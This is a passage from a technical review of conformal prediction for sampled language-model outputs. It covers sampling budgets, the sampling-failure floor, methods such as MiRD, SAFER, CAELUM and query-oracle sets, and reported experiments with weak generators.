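- The model gives acceptable answers enough probability that a practical number of draws finds one on at least a 1−ε share of prompts.

Quach and colleagues' proof uses neither quality, so the guarantee holds even when the model is weak. They treat both as practical concerns, because if the model lacks them, some combinations of ε and sampling budget become unreachable and calibration returns a null result.

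Whether an acceptable answer exists depends on the acceptance rule as well as the model. For example, if a test suite contains an error, there may be no program that passes it, in which case a better model would not help.

### Draws needed at a known success rate

The success probability a generator needs depends on the number of draws. If each draw succeeds independently with the same probability p, all k draws fail with probability (1 − p)^k, as in the toy example above. Keeping this probability at or below ε takes log ε / log(1 − p) draws, rounded up. With ε = 0.1, the user needs 11 draws if p = 0.2 and 114 if p = 0.02.

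| Success rate p | Draws for ε = 0.1 | Draws for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.02 | 114 | 228 |
| 0.002 | 1,151 | 2,301 |

Making ε ten times smaller only doubles the number of draws, but making p ten times smaller multiplies that number by about ten. If p is zero, no number of draws is enough.

By the same inequality, a fixed budget of K draws requires a success rate of p ≥ 1 − ε^(1/K). For ε = 0.1, p must be at least 0.11 with 20 draws and 0.023 with 100.

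Rahman and Pokharel (2026), in *Rethinking Structured Generation*, prove the same formula for systems that turn requests into database queries and charts. They add that a system can choose a valid candidate only if one is among the draws, and that even then it may not choose it. The formula therefore describes the best case, in which the user keeps every draw.

### Why an average success rate misleads

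Real prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose that the coding assistant succeeds on half of its draws for 80% of prompts, and on only 1% of its draws for the other 20%. Its average success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.402. Putting p = 0.402 into the formula suggests that five draws are enough for ε = 0.1. The true miss rate after k draws is

0.8 × 0.5^k + 0.2 × 0.99^k,

which is 21.5% at k = 5. After 20 draws the easy prompts almost never fail, but the generator still fails on 82% of the hard ones, or about 16% of all prompts.

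| Draws | Miss rate if p were 0.402 on every prompt | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| 20 | 0.003% | 16.4% |
| 69 | practically 0% | 10.0% |
| 138 | practically 0% | 5.0% |

This generator needs 69 draws to reach an error level of 10%. A generator that succeeds on 20% of its draws for every prompt needs only 11, although its average success rate is half as high. Someone who chose between them by accuracy on a single attempt would therefore pick the one that needs more draws.

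The error always goes in this direction because (1 − p)^k is convex in p for any k above 1. Its average over prompts with different values of p is therefore higher than its value at the average p.

Quach and colleagues also object to the simple formula because draws for the same prompt are not independent. One reason, as the mixture shows, is that each failure makes it more likely that the prompt is a hard one. The first draw has a 40% chance of success. After five failures, there is an 88% chance that the prompt is hard, and the sixth draw has less than a 7% chance of success. After ten failures, the next draw has a chance of about 1.2%.

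Real models show the same flattening. In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, gave no acceptable answer to a trivia question. Under the strictest of their five acceptance rules, it failed on 13.5% of questions after 5 draws, 10.1% after 10 and 7.6% after 20. If every question had the same success rate, going from 5 to 10 draws would have squared the failure rate, reducing it to 1.8%. Under the most lenient rule, the model failed on 0.4% of questions after 20 draws, so the same model can be good enough for one acceptance rule and too weak for another.

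### Choosing the sampling budget

A larger budget widens the range of error levels a method can reach. Quach and colleagues describe this range for a fixed K. It runs from the miss rate when all K draws are kept to the miss rate when only the first is kept. In the mixture with K = 20, this is 16.4% to 59.8%. Above 59.8% the task is trivial, because one draw is enough. A calibrated method also needs some margin for sampling error, so the lowest level it can certify is a little above the lower end.

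They recommend using a separate development set to choose K, taking into account how many draws the user is willing to make in the worst case. A user who instead kept raising K until the calibration set gave a usable result would be fitting the procedure to the data meant to test it.

The budget can vary by prompt. In the mixture, if the user could recognise the hard prompts in advance, 7 draws for each easy prompt and 76 for each hard one would bring the miss rate just below 10%. The average would be about 21 draws per prompt instead of 69. In *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction*, Zheng and Zhu (2026) apply this idea to numerical outputs, where the returned set is a union of balls around the samples. They prove that each extra draw adds less coverage than the one before, and they train a rule that gives more draws to inputs with several plausible outcomes. In a test on predicting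 taxi routes in Porto, the rule drew more samples near junctions and fewer on straight roads. With five draws per input on average, the sets covered about 37% less area than with a fixed count.

With balls, a user can increase the radius to cover a truth that a sample narrowly misses, but this doesn't work for a program that fails its tests. Allocating draws better saves money on programs, but the hard prompts still need their 76 draws.

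### Forecasting the miss rate from a few draws

Before generating 69 draws for every prompt, a team would want to know whether that many are likely to be enough. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast pass@k at large k from a small number of attempts. If a user keeps all k draws, the miss rate is one minus pass@k, so a forecast of pass@k also gives a forecast of the miss rate.

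The three-step forecast is based on the assumption that success rates across prompts follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The number of successes on each prompt then follows a beta-binomial distribution.

1. Draw some candidates for each prompt, and record the number of attempts and successes.
2. Find the values of a and b that make these counts most likely.
3. Average (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution to get the expected miss rate after k draws.

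For a beta distribution, the average in step 3 is a product of k fractions:

b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+k−1)/(a+b+k−1).

Suppose the fit gives a = b = 0.5, which means most prompts are either very easy or very hard for the generator. The average success rate is 50%. The forecast miss rate is 12.5% after 20 draws, 10% after 32 and 5% after 128. If every prompt had a 50% success rate, four draws would bring the miss rate below 10% and five would bring it below 5%.

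At large k, the forecast miss rate falls roughly in proportion to k^(−a), where a smaller a means more very hard prompts, those with p near 0. Easy prompts hardly affect the miss rate in this range, since 50 draws will almost certainly include a success whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. Kazdan and colleagues therefore use most of their attempts on the problems with the fewest successes so far.

They tested the forecasts on competition programming, mathematics problems and prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. They calculated the true pass@k from 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, then used far smaller samples to forecast pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were closer to the truth than those of two earlier methods. One of these, which fits a straight line on logarithmic scales, often predicted success rates above 100%.

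Kazdan and colleagues assume that p is above zero for every problem, so their forecast miss rate always falls towards zero as k grows and can't show that an error level is unreachable. If a generator has no chance of success on 5% of prompts, its miss rate will never fall below 5%. A few dozen failures on a prompt can't show whether p is zero or just small, because a prompt with p = 0.01 fails 50 times in a row about 60% of the time. The beta distribution may also fit the real success rates badly, and Kazdan and colleagues warn that the forecast can then stay wrong however many attempts it uses.

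The forecast is model-based, so it has no coverage guarantee. A team can use it to choose K, then calibrate on other data.

### The sampling-failure floor

Once K is fixed, there is a limit that no choice of scores or thresholds can get around. The sampling-failure floor is the probability that none of the K candidates for a new prompt is acceptable:

floor = P( A(X, y) = 0 for every one of the K candidates y ).

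The method selects its set from these K candidates, so the set misses whenever none of them is acceptable. Its miss rate is therefore at least the floor. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) state this as a proposition in *Beyond Surface Statistics* and conclude that a user who wants a lower error level has to change the budget, how the model samples, or how the method groups answers.

In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Ye Li and colleagues call the lowest reachable error level the minimum risk level. To estimate it, they draw K candidates for each of n calibration prompts and count the m prompts with no acceptable candidate. The estimate is m/(n+1), and they prove that a calibrated set meets any error level α at or above it.

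The set contains every candidate whose confidence score is at least 1 − λ, so increasing λ can only add candidates and reduce the number of misses among the calibration prompts. The method chooses the smallest λ at which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. The added 1 covers the case where the new prompt is also a miss, so at most a share α of all n + 1 prompts are misses at this λ. The rest of the proof is the exchangeability argument given above for conformal risk control.

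### A gap of one prompt

The theorem's stated condition is slightly too weak for its own threshold rule. At the highest λ the set contains all K candidates, so the number of misses can't fall below m. The rule can therefore find a threshold only if

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

whereas the theorem asks only for m/(n + 1) ≤ α. In deriving the computed minimum, Li and colleagues write that they replace the new prompt's unknown result with its upper bound of 1. That would give (m + 1)/(n + 1), but their formula leaves the 1 out.

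If m = 6 of n = 49 calibration prompts have no acceptable candidate, the computed minimum is 6/50 = 0.12, so α = 0.13 meets the stated condition. But the threshold rule needs (misses + 1)/50 ≤ 0.13, which allows at most five misses, and those six prompts are misses at every λ. The lowest error level for which a threshold exists is 7/50 = 0.14.

Wang and colleagues use the same formula, m/(n+1), with ordinary split conformal prediction, and the same gap appears. They give an infinite score to each calibration prompt without an acceptable answer. With 49 calibration prompts and α = 0.13, the threshold is the 44th smallest score, but only 43 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns every candidate. In their validity proof, a prompt counts as covered when its score is no larger than the threshold. With an infinite threshold, even a new prompt with no acceptable candidate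 counts as covered.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) also returns every candidate when no threshold qualifies, but its theorem assumes that the loss at the highest setting is at most α in every case. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that this loss is zero. Neither assumption holds here, because a prompt with no acceptable candidate has a loss of 1 even when the set contains all K candidates. At α = 0.13, the user who returns everything gets a miss rate equal to the true floor, which may be above or below 13%.

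To repair this, the user abstains whenever α < (m+1)/(n+1). Abstention then acts as the highest setting, with zero loss, so the proof applies.

The gap is always 1/(n+1). With 49 prompts it is two percentage points, which could matter to a clinic with few judged cases. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, which used 2,000 calibration questions, it is 0.05 points, too small to notice. Coverage in those experiments typically fell short of the target when α was below the computed floor and met or closely tracked it when α was above, which supports treating the floor as a practical boundary.

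### The computed value is an estimate

The true floor depends only on the generator, the prompts, the acceptance rule and K, while m/(n+1) and (m+1)/(n+1) also vary with the calibration set. On average over calibration sets, m/(n+1) is slightly below the true floor. Hu and colleagues prove that (m+1)/(n+1) is at or above it on average. They stress that this holds only on average, so the value from one calibration set can still be too low.

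Suppose the true floor is 14%, and a team with 49 calibration prompts wants α = 0.13. Even under the repaired condition, the team gets a threshold if m is 5 or less, which happens with about 30% of calibration sets. Its sets then miss at least 14% of the time. This doesn't violate the marginal guarantee, because that guarantee also averages over the other 70% of calibration sets, where the team abstains.

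A team that wants protection against an unlucky calibration set needs the two-level form, but when n is small, this form can certify only error levels well above the observed failure rate. With 6 failures among 49 prompts (about 12%) and δ = 0.05, the lowest error level that a binomial test can certify is about 23%. *SAFER* (2025), which calibrates the number of draws, uses an upper bound of this kind on the miss rate at each budget and abstains if even the largest budget fails. The table compares the figures at about the same observed failure rate.

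| Lowest error level | 6 failures in 49 prompts | 245 failures in 1,999 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula, m/(n+1) | 12% | 12.25% |
| Needed for a threshold, (m+1)/(n+1) | 14% | 12.3% |
| Two-level form, δ = 0.05 | about 23% | about 13.5% |

The count of failures also helps explain a null result. If a team wants ε = 0.1 and 245 of 1,999 prompts have no acceptable candidate, the generator is almost certainly too weak at this budget, and more calibration data won't help. If 2 of 40 prompts fail, the observed rate is only 5%, but a generator whose true failure rate is 10% would have two or fewer failures in 40 prompts 22% of the time. That team needs more judged prompts to tell whether the generator is too weak.

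An error level just above the floor is reachable only with large sets. Hu and colleagues split the total miss rate into two parts:

miss rate = floor + (1 − floor) × P(selection removes every acceptable candidate, given that there was one).

If the floor is 12% and the target is 14%, selection can discard every acceptable candidate on at most 2.3% of the prompts that had one, so the method has to keep nearly all candidates unless its scores are very good. If the target is 20%, this limit rises to 9.1%, and the method can discard far more candidates.

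## What can still be promised when the generator sometimes never succeeds?

A coverage guarantee allows errors on a share α of prompts, and these can include prompts for which the generator never produces an acceptable candidate. If such prompts make up more than that share, the guarantee has to change, and researchers have proposed at least five ways to do this.

Suppose a team has judged 25 programs from a coding assistant for each of 1,000 calibration prompts. On 300 of these prompts no program passes, and the assistant would never solve them however many programs it wrote. The next 1,000 prompts have the same mix, and the team wants 90% coverage (α = 0.1). It can't cover 900 of them with programs, because only 700 have a working program among their candidates.

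### Calibrating only on the successes

The simplest approach is to drop the 300 failures and run split conformal prediction on the other 700 prompts. This happens almost by default, because a prompt with no acceptable candidate has no score. Ilia Azizi explains in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* that ConU, a 2024 method for free-text answers, requires a correct candidate for every calibration prompt and assumes that one exists for every new prompt. Hu and colleagues criticise ConU and several similar methods for discarding the prompts that break this assumption.

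The guarantee then has a condition attached:

P( some y in C(X) has A(X, y) = 1 | at least one of the K candidates is acceptable ) ≥ 1 − α.

If whole cases are exchangeable, the cases with a success are still exchangeable among themselves, so the usual rank argument works within that group.

In the invented case, the threshold is the 631st smallest of 700 scores. The sets cover about 630 of the 700 solvable new prompts and none of the other 300, so coverage over all 1,000 is about 63%. The guarantee is true but hard to use, because it applies only to solvable prompts, and the team can't tell from a new prompt's 25 unjudged programs whether it is solvable. If the team reads the result as 90% coverage of all prompts, it will expect about 100 misses when there are actually about 370.

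The problem also shows up in real tests. TRON, a 2025 method that calibrates the number of draws, relies on the same assumption. *SAFER* tests TRON on TriviaQA with OpenChat-3.5, a small open model. The target was for at most 3% of questions to lack an acceptable answer among the draws, but more than 6% did.

### Keeping the failures in the calibration set

In MiRD, Hu and colleagues keep the failures in the calibration data and give them the worst possible score. An answer's score is one minus the share of samples that agree with it in meaning, so a reference answer that no sample gives has a score of 1. MiRD sets its threshold from all the calibration scores and estimates the failure rate separately.

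The overall bound follows from the split of the total miss rate given earlier. Let f be the sampling-failure rate, and suppose the filter removes the last acceptable candidate on at most a share α of the other prompts. The total miss rate is then at most

f + (1 − f)α = α + (1 − α)f.

For f, Hu and colleagues use (m+1)/(n+1), which here is 301/1,001, or 30.1%. The bound on the total is 37.1%, so average coverage is at least 62.9%. This is almost the same as before, but it now applies to every prompt, including those that can't succeed.

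The sets are different, though. The threshold is the 901st smallest of 1,000 scores, and the largest 300 all equal 1, so the threshold is 1 and the filter now keeps every program. Real coverage is 70%, the highest possible.

When failures are rarer than α, keeping them in the calibration set gives a lower miss rate than the MiRD bound suggests. About αn of the n calibration scores lie above the threshold. Of these, fn belong to failures and the other (α − f)n to prompts that succeeded. New prompts therefore miss at a rate of about f because of sampling and about α − f because of filtering, for a total of about α. So ordinary conformal calibration, with failures given the worst score, controls the total miss rate when the target is comfortably above the floor. If the team in the invented case accepted α = 0.35, it would miss on about 35% of prompts, while the MiRD bound would be 55%. The bound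 is loose because the failures raise the threshold, so the filter removes the last acceptable candidate on far fewer than a share α of the other prompts.

The proof also assumes that the score of a successful new prompt is exchangeable with all the calibration scores. This can't be literally true here, because a sampled answer always scores below 1 and the failures score exactly 1. The error is on the safe side, since extra scores of 1 can only raise the threshold. Hu and colleagues offer this as a second argument for validity.

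The MiRD experiments used eight open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and questions from TriviaQA, CoQA (which asks about a supplied passage) and Natural Questions (which collects real users' queries). By default, an answer was acceptable if a language model rated its similarity to the reference above 0.6. With LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, 4.86% of questions had no acceptable answer after 5 draws and 2.35% had none after 20. The corresponding bounds averaged 4.91% and 2.39%. Under a rule based on logical entailment, the failure rate after 5 draws was 17.8%, falling to 6.9% with the 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

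This part of the test could hardly have failed, however tight the bounds look. Hu and colleagues randomly split each pool of questions into calibration and test halves 500 times. On average the two halves have the same failure rate, and the bound adds a small amount to it. The total miss rate also stayed below its bound for all eight models on TriviaQA.

MiRD's sets were larger than ConU's at the same α, and their size varied more between easy and hard questions. Hu and colleagues see this as a benefit of keeping the whole calibration set, but part of the difference arises simply because MiRD's filter is more lenient. With a failure rate of 4.86% and α = 0.1, it removes about as few answers as a success-only method's filter would at α = 0.054, so comparing the methods at the same α does not compare equally strict filters.

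### Limiting the failure rate before filtering

*SAFER* uses two error levels, α for sampling and β for filtering, and works as follows.

1. For each budget s up to a cap M, count the calibration prompts with no acceptable answer among the first s draws.
2. Turn each count into a Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the highest true failure rate at which a count this low would still have a probability of at least δ.
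3. Choose the smallest budget whose limit is at most α. If even M draws are not enough, abstain.
4. Calibrate the filter at level β, using only the calibration prompts that succeed within the chosen budget.

Step 3 compares many limits with α but needs no correction for multiple tests. Extra draws can't turn a success into a failure, so the failure counts and their limits never rise as s increases. The user can therefore choose too small a budget only if the limit at the largest inadequate budget is misleadingly low, which happens with probability at most δ.

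The total miss rate is then at most α + β − αβ. In the invented case, the limit for 300 failures in 1,000 is about 32.5% at δ = 0.05, so the team abstains on every prompt, including the 700 it could have helped with. If it relaxes α to 0.33 and sets β = 0.1, the total miss rate is at most 39.7%, so coverage is at least 60.3%. This coverage is slightly below MiRD's figure because the limit also protects against an unlucky calibration set.

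That protection is incomplete. *SAFER* states its overall guarantee in the two-level form, which means it should hold for at least a 1 − δ share of calibration sets. The sampling limit has this form, but the filter uses conformal risk control, which controls only the average miss rate over calibration sets. For a particular set, the filter's miss rate can exceed β. That rate would typically vary by about one percentage point with 700 successful prompts and about four with 50. *SAFER* also uses the same prompts to choose the budget and to calibrate the filter, whereas SCOPE-Gen sets aside separate data for each stage.

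The experiments used five open models on TriviaQA, CoQA and ScienceQA, a set of science questions. Average error stayed below the bound throughout. With LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA at α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, however, the bound was 43% and the average error was 41.75%, with a standard deviation of 1.95 points, so roughly a quarter of the individual splits probably exceeded the bound. Some of this spread is noise from measuring error on only 1,000 test questions, so the figures neither refute nor support the two-level claim.

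Filtering helped where the score was informative. On TriviaQA with the same model, a filter at β = 0.1 cut the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. On CoQA, which was harder, the share of questions for which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had produced no acceptable answer fell from 37.2% after one draw to about 22.3% after 19, then levelled off. No target much below 22% was reachable, so the filtering tests on CoQA used α = 0.25.

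With GPT-4o-mini on CoQA, the filter scored each answer by how often it recurred, because the model's internal probabilities weren't available. For every total allowance from 28.75% to 40%, the filter left error at 22.9%, the same as after sampling alone. At an allowance of 47.5%, error jumped to 39.0%. In a small sample, the recurrence rate can take only a few values, so a small change in β can leave the threshold where it is or move it a long way.

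### Predicting which prompts will succeed

MiRD and SAFER estimate how many prompts will fail. Azizi also tries to identify which ones. Before the model generates anything, a classifier predicts from each question whether any sampled answer will match the reference. The user calibrates on the questions the classifier accepts, and the guarantee covers only new questions it accepts.

Let ρ be the share of accepted questions that turn out to have no match. Azizi proves that

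1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage among accepted questions ≤ 1 − ρ.

For the lower bound, split conformal prediction within the accepted group ensures that a new question's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. A question with such a score is covered unless it has no match, and at most a share ρ of accepted questions have no match. The upper bound holds because a covered question must have a match.

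Suppose the classifier accepts 600 of the 1,000 new prompts in the invented case, and 30 of these are unsolvable. Then ρ is 5%, and coverage among the 600 is between 85% and 95%. The other 400 have no guarantee. If the classifier accepts 750 prompts and 90 are unsolvable, ρ is 12% and coverage among the 750 can't exceed 88%, so the 90% target can't be met. A perfect classifier would accept only the 700 solvable prompts, and the sets would cover at least 630 of them. That is 63% of all prompts, the same as when calibrating on the successes, but the team would know which prompts the guarantee covers.

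Azizi's method, CAELUM, has the model write five clarified versions of each question and answer each version ten times. It groups the 50 answers by meaning and ranks the groups by size. A calibration question's score is the share of answers in the groups ranked above the one that matches the reference, or 1 if no group matches. A weight then enlarges the sets for questions whose answers disagree. Disagreement between clarified versions counts as a sign of ambiguity, and disagreement within one version as a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

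The weight for lack of knowledge made little difference to average set size, which was about 2.21 whether Azizi tuned the weight or left it out. With calibration on all questions at a 90% target, coverage exactly equalled the share of questions with a match in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. In those cases, as with MiRD, the filter removed nothing, because too many calibration questions had the worst score.

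The classifier helped, but coverage still fell short of the 90% target. In Azizi's tests with five models on six sets of questions, coverage averaged 74% among accepted questions and 65% overall. By the theorem, coverage of 74% means that between about 16% and 26% of accepted questions had no match. Given one question with a match and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly only about 67% of the time. These averages leave out 42 of 120 evaluations, in which the classifier was close to guessing or all the questions in a split had the same label.

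### Adding "anything else" to the set

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 90% target for all prompts and changes what counts as coverage. In its method, conformal prediction with a query oracle, a set may contain sampled answers and an element called "Everything Else", which stands for every answer not sampled. A set with all the samples and this element contains every possible answer, so any target can be reached with any generator. The aim is then to use the element as rarely as possible for a given average number of draws.

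In the invented case, programs can cover at most 700 of the 900 prompts that must be covered. The other 200 have to come from the 300 unsolvable prompts, so at least 200 sets must include "anything else".

To decide which sets need it, the method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the right answer has not yet appeared. The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of answers seen exactly once, N₁, by the number of draws, t. If ten draws for a question give one answer five times, a second answer twice, and three others once each, the estimate is 3/10.

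To see why this works, pick one of the ten draws at random. Its answer is absent from the other nine exactly when that answer occurred once, which has probability N₁/t. Because the draws are independent, the chosen draw is like a fresh one made after the other nine. N₁/t is therefore an unbiased estimate of the missing mass after nine draws, which is close to the missing mass after ten. This estimates the chance that the generator's next answer is new. Right answers must follow the same distribution as the generator's answers for it to also estimate the chance that the right answer is unseen.

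Noorani and colleagues also need to know how much another draw would help. Another draw helps if it produces the right answer and no earlier draw has. The corresponding event among past draws is that a random pair match each other and none of the rest. If N₂ answers occurred exactly twice among the t draws, the probability of this is about 2N₂/t². In the example this is 2/100, so one more draw should lower the missing mass by about two percentage points.

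The best policy is to keep drawing for a prompt until this gain falls below a cut-off that is the same for all prompts. If the cut-offs differed, moving a draw from a prompt where it gains less to one where it gains more could lower the average missing mass. The user sets the cut-off so that the average number of draws stays within the budget. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are noisy when there are few draws. For example, if the first three answers all differ, N₂ is zero and so is the estimated gain, even though most of the likely answers may still be unseen.

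Calibration then scores both kinds of element on one scale. A sampled answer scores one minus its estimated probability, and "anything else" scores two minus the estimated missing mass. As the threshold rises, sets admit sampled answers first, then "anything else", starting with the prompts that have the highest estimated missing mass. In the invented case, the threshold is the 901st smallest calibration score. The 700 solvable prompts have scores of at most 1, so the threshold is the 201st smallest score among the 300 failures. Every new prompt with at least as much estimated missing mass as that failure gets "anything else" in its set. Coverage requires only exchangeability, so bad estimates add "anything else" to more sets but don't invalidate the guarantee.

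Noorani and colleagues compared this method with conformal language modeling and SCOPE-Gen on three tasks: naming a shape from drawing code, solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and reasoning about dates. They added "anything else" to the two older methods' possible outputs and gave their own method the same average number of draws. The table shows how often each method used "anything else".

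| Task | Target coverage | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Query oracle method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

A separate comparison used an average of 30 draws per prompt for shapes, 7 for GSM8K and 20 for dates. "Anything else" was less common when draws went where they helped most than when every prompt got the same number. Adding the missing-mass score reduced it further.

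The gains are large, but each task had only 250 or 300 prompts, half of them used for calibration. On GSM8K, the 16% figure varied by 14 points between splits. The older methods were also at a disadvantage because neither was designed to use such an element sparingly.

### The invented case under each method

| Method | What the team gets for 1,000 prompts at α = 0.1 | What the guarantee covers |
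|---|---|---|
| Calibrating on successes | 1,000 sets, about 630 with a working program | 90% of the 700 solvable prompts, which the team can't identify |
| MiRD (Hu and colleagues) | 1,000 unfiltered sets, 700 with a working program | 62.9% of all prompts, on average over calibration sets |
| *SAFER* | No sets | Nothing at this level; about 60% of all prompts at α = 0.33 and β = 0.1 |
| CAELUM (Azizi), with ρ = 5% | 600 sets, 510 to 570 with a working program | At least 85% of 600 prompts, which the team can identify |
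| Query oracle (Noorani and colleagues) | 1,000 sets, at least 200 with "anything else" | 90% of all prompts, counting "anything else" as a success |

Only the query oracle method reaches 90% over all prompts, but it doesn't produce a working program for more prompts than the other methods do. It treats "anything else" much as Generative Prediction Sets treat an abstention, except that the user still sees the sampled candidates.

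### Is a set with "anything else" informative?

Noorani and colleagues themselves write that a set that rules out no answer "offers no useful information". Such a set can still be useful as a warning if it appears mostly on prompts where the generator has failed.

The guarantee doesn't ensure this. Suppose the missing mass identifies failures perfectly in the invented case. The team then attaches "anything else" to 200 unsolvable prompts, and 700 of the other 800 sets (87.5%) contain a working program. If the missing mass is instead unrelated to failure, the team has to attach "anything else" to two-thirds of all prompts, about 667, to catch 200 of the 300 failures. Of the 333 sets without it, 70% contain a working program, the same share as if the team had never attached it. Coverage over all prompts is 90% in both cases, but the sets without "anything else" fall short of 90% even when the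 missing mass identifies failures perfectly.

Azizi tested the warning on 29 combinations of model and dataset, with 50 answers per question and a target of 90%. Given one question with a match and one without, the Good–Turing estimate ranked them correctly 55% of the time, little better than chance. A detector that CAELUM trains on judged answers was correct 78% of the time.

| | Query oracle calibration | CAELUM detector |
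|---|---|---|
| Questions with a warning | 84.8% | 45.9% |
| Share of warnings where no answer matched | 38.4% | 56.9% |
| Coverage, counting correct warnings | 98.7% | 92.4% |

About a third of questions in Azizi's main experiments had no match, so a warning that is right 38% of the time is close to random. Azizi compared a rival method with CAELUM and tested only its calibration step, without the adaptive drawing. The result still casts doubt on how far the good GSM8K figures carry over to factual questions.

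One likely reason is that a generator can be consistently wrong. If a model gives the same false date ten times, no answer has occurred exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. "Anything else" then has the worst possible score, 2. In the invented case, if 100 or more of the 300 failures were like this, the threshold would be 2, and all 1,000 sets would include "anything else". Long outputs such as programs cause the opposite problem. Unless the user groups the outputs by what they do, almost every one is unique, and the estimated missing mass is close to 1 for easy and hard prompts alike.

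A team can test the warnings before showing them to users. On judged prompts not used for calibration, it can count how many sets with "anything else" lack an acceptable candidate, and how many sets without it contain one.

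## What have tests with weak and weakly aligned generators found?

A generator can be weakly aligned with an acceptance rule in two ways. It may rarely produce acceptable candidates, or it may produce them but give them no better scores than unacceptable ones. In theory, rare successes raise the sampling-failure floor, while poor scores make the returned sets larger without changing the floor.

Suppose two coding assistants each write 20 programs per prompt, and a team wants an error level of α = 0.1. Assistant A writes no working program for 20% of prompts, but always gives a working program the top score on the rest. Its sets miss on 20% of prompts whether they contain one program or all 20, so the team can't reach the target. Assistant B fails on 5% of prompts and writes four working programs for each of the others, but its scores are random. The team can reach the target by keeping ten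 programs per prompt, because a random ten leave out all four working ones only 4.3% of the time. If B's scores were as good as A's, one program per prompt would be enough.

### Coverage above and below the floor

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* reports the broadest test of the floor. Ye Li and colleagues ran five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on six collections of questions covering trivia, reading comprehension, science, medicine and finance. Each model answered 4,000 questions per collection, 20 times each. An answer was acceptable if a similarity model scored its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or higher.

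When Li and colleagues relaxed the similarity requirement to 0.6 and 0.5, coverage again fell short below the estimated floor and held above it. Their experiments, like the MiRD experiments, used random splits, so they don't test whether a floor estimated on one kind of question holds for another.

A stricter acceptance rule raised the floor and generally required larger sets at the same α. A larger sampling budget lowered the floor, but each extra draw lowered it by less than the one before.

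Li and colleagues also compared the 20 samples with the single answer that the model considered most likely. The share of questions with an acceptable answer among the samples was generally higher than the accuracy of the single answer, and the gap grew as the rule became stricter. They call the comparison fair because a user can always take the highest-scoring answer from a set. But the higher figure is the success rate of someone who keeps all 20 answers and can recognise a good one, not the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer.

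To test the scores, they removed parts of their scoring formula, which combines the model's uncertainty, an answer's similarity to the other samples, and the number of samples with the same meaning. Coverage stayed broadly stable, but the average set size changed noticeably. The theory predicts this for poor scores, but every version tested was still a sensible score, and a misleading one could enlarge the sets much more.

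### Match rates on factual questions

Azizi's experiments in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* include much weaker generators. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of 50 answers matched the reference.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100.0 | 91.4 | 96.1 |
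| TriviaQA (trivia) | 78.0 | 84.7 | 68.7 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| OpenNQ (real users' queries) | 63.7 | 67.0 | 51.7 |
| PopQA (facts about named subjects) | 53.6 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 35.6 | 42.6 | 21.2 |

On SimpleQA, Gemma gave a matching answer to only 106 of 500 questions. Coverage of 90% would require 450, so no method of choosing among its answers could reach that. Of the six collections, only AmbigInst allowed 90% coverage with any of these models.

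The quality of the scores hardly matters when the floor is this high. Azizi tested 30 combinations of model and collection, some of them using two larger Qwen3 models, and found that 97.7% of the sets calibrated for 90% coverage contained every distinct answer the model had given. Worse scores could therefore barely have made the sets larger.

An overly strict matching rule explains little of the shortfall. A language model re-examined 4,118 cases that the rule had counted as failures and accepted 168 of them, which raised the match rates by at most 5 percentage points. A second model accepted only 73 of those 168. Neither model checked the answers that the rule had accepted, so the true match rates could also be lower.

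### Can more samples repair a weak generator?

Azizi also varied the number of answers per question from 5 to 50. This raised the match rate by 3.0 to 13.8 percentage points, excluding the four combinations that already had match rates of 90% or more. Most of the gain came from the first answers added. On PopQA, going from 5 to 50 answers added 3.4 to 9.6 points, and the best model, Qwen3-32B, reached only 57.2%.

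Larger models helped a little. With the same number of samples, the overall match rate rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. Azizi then passed difficult PopQA questions from smaller models to Qwen3-32B. This let the method answer and cover, on average, at most 1.3% of the questions on which it would otherwise have abstained.

One reason is that the models tend to fail on the same questions. Pairs of the three models in the table agreed on whether a question had a match about 81% of the time, whereas they would have agreed 50–53% of the time if their failures had been unrelated.

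Repeated samples from one model share their errors even more. The draws for a prompt are independent, but they come from the same distribution, so extra draws can't correct an error in that distribution. A model that has learned the wrong birth year for a singer will give that year in most samples.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of repetition on problems with many valid answers. In one task, a model must propose causal graphs that fit a set of experimental results, and a program has listed every graph that fits. The paper measures validity, the share of proposals that fit, and recovery, the share of all valid answers that the model finds.

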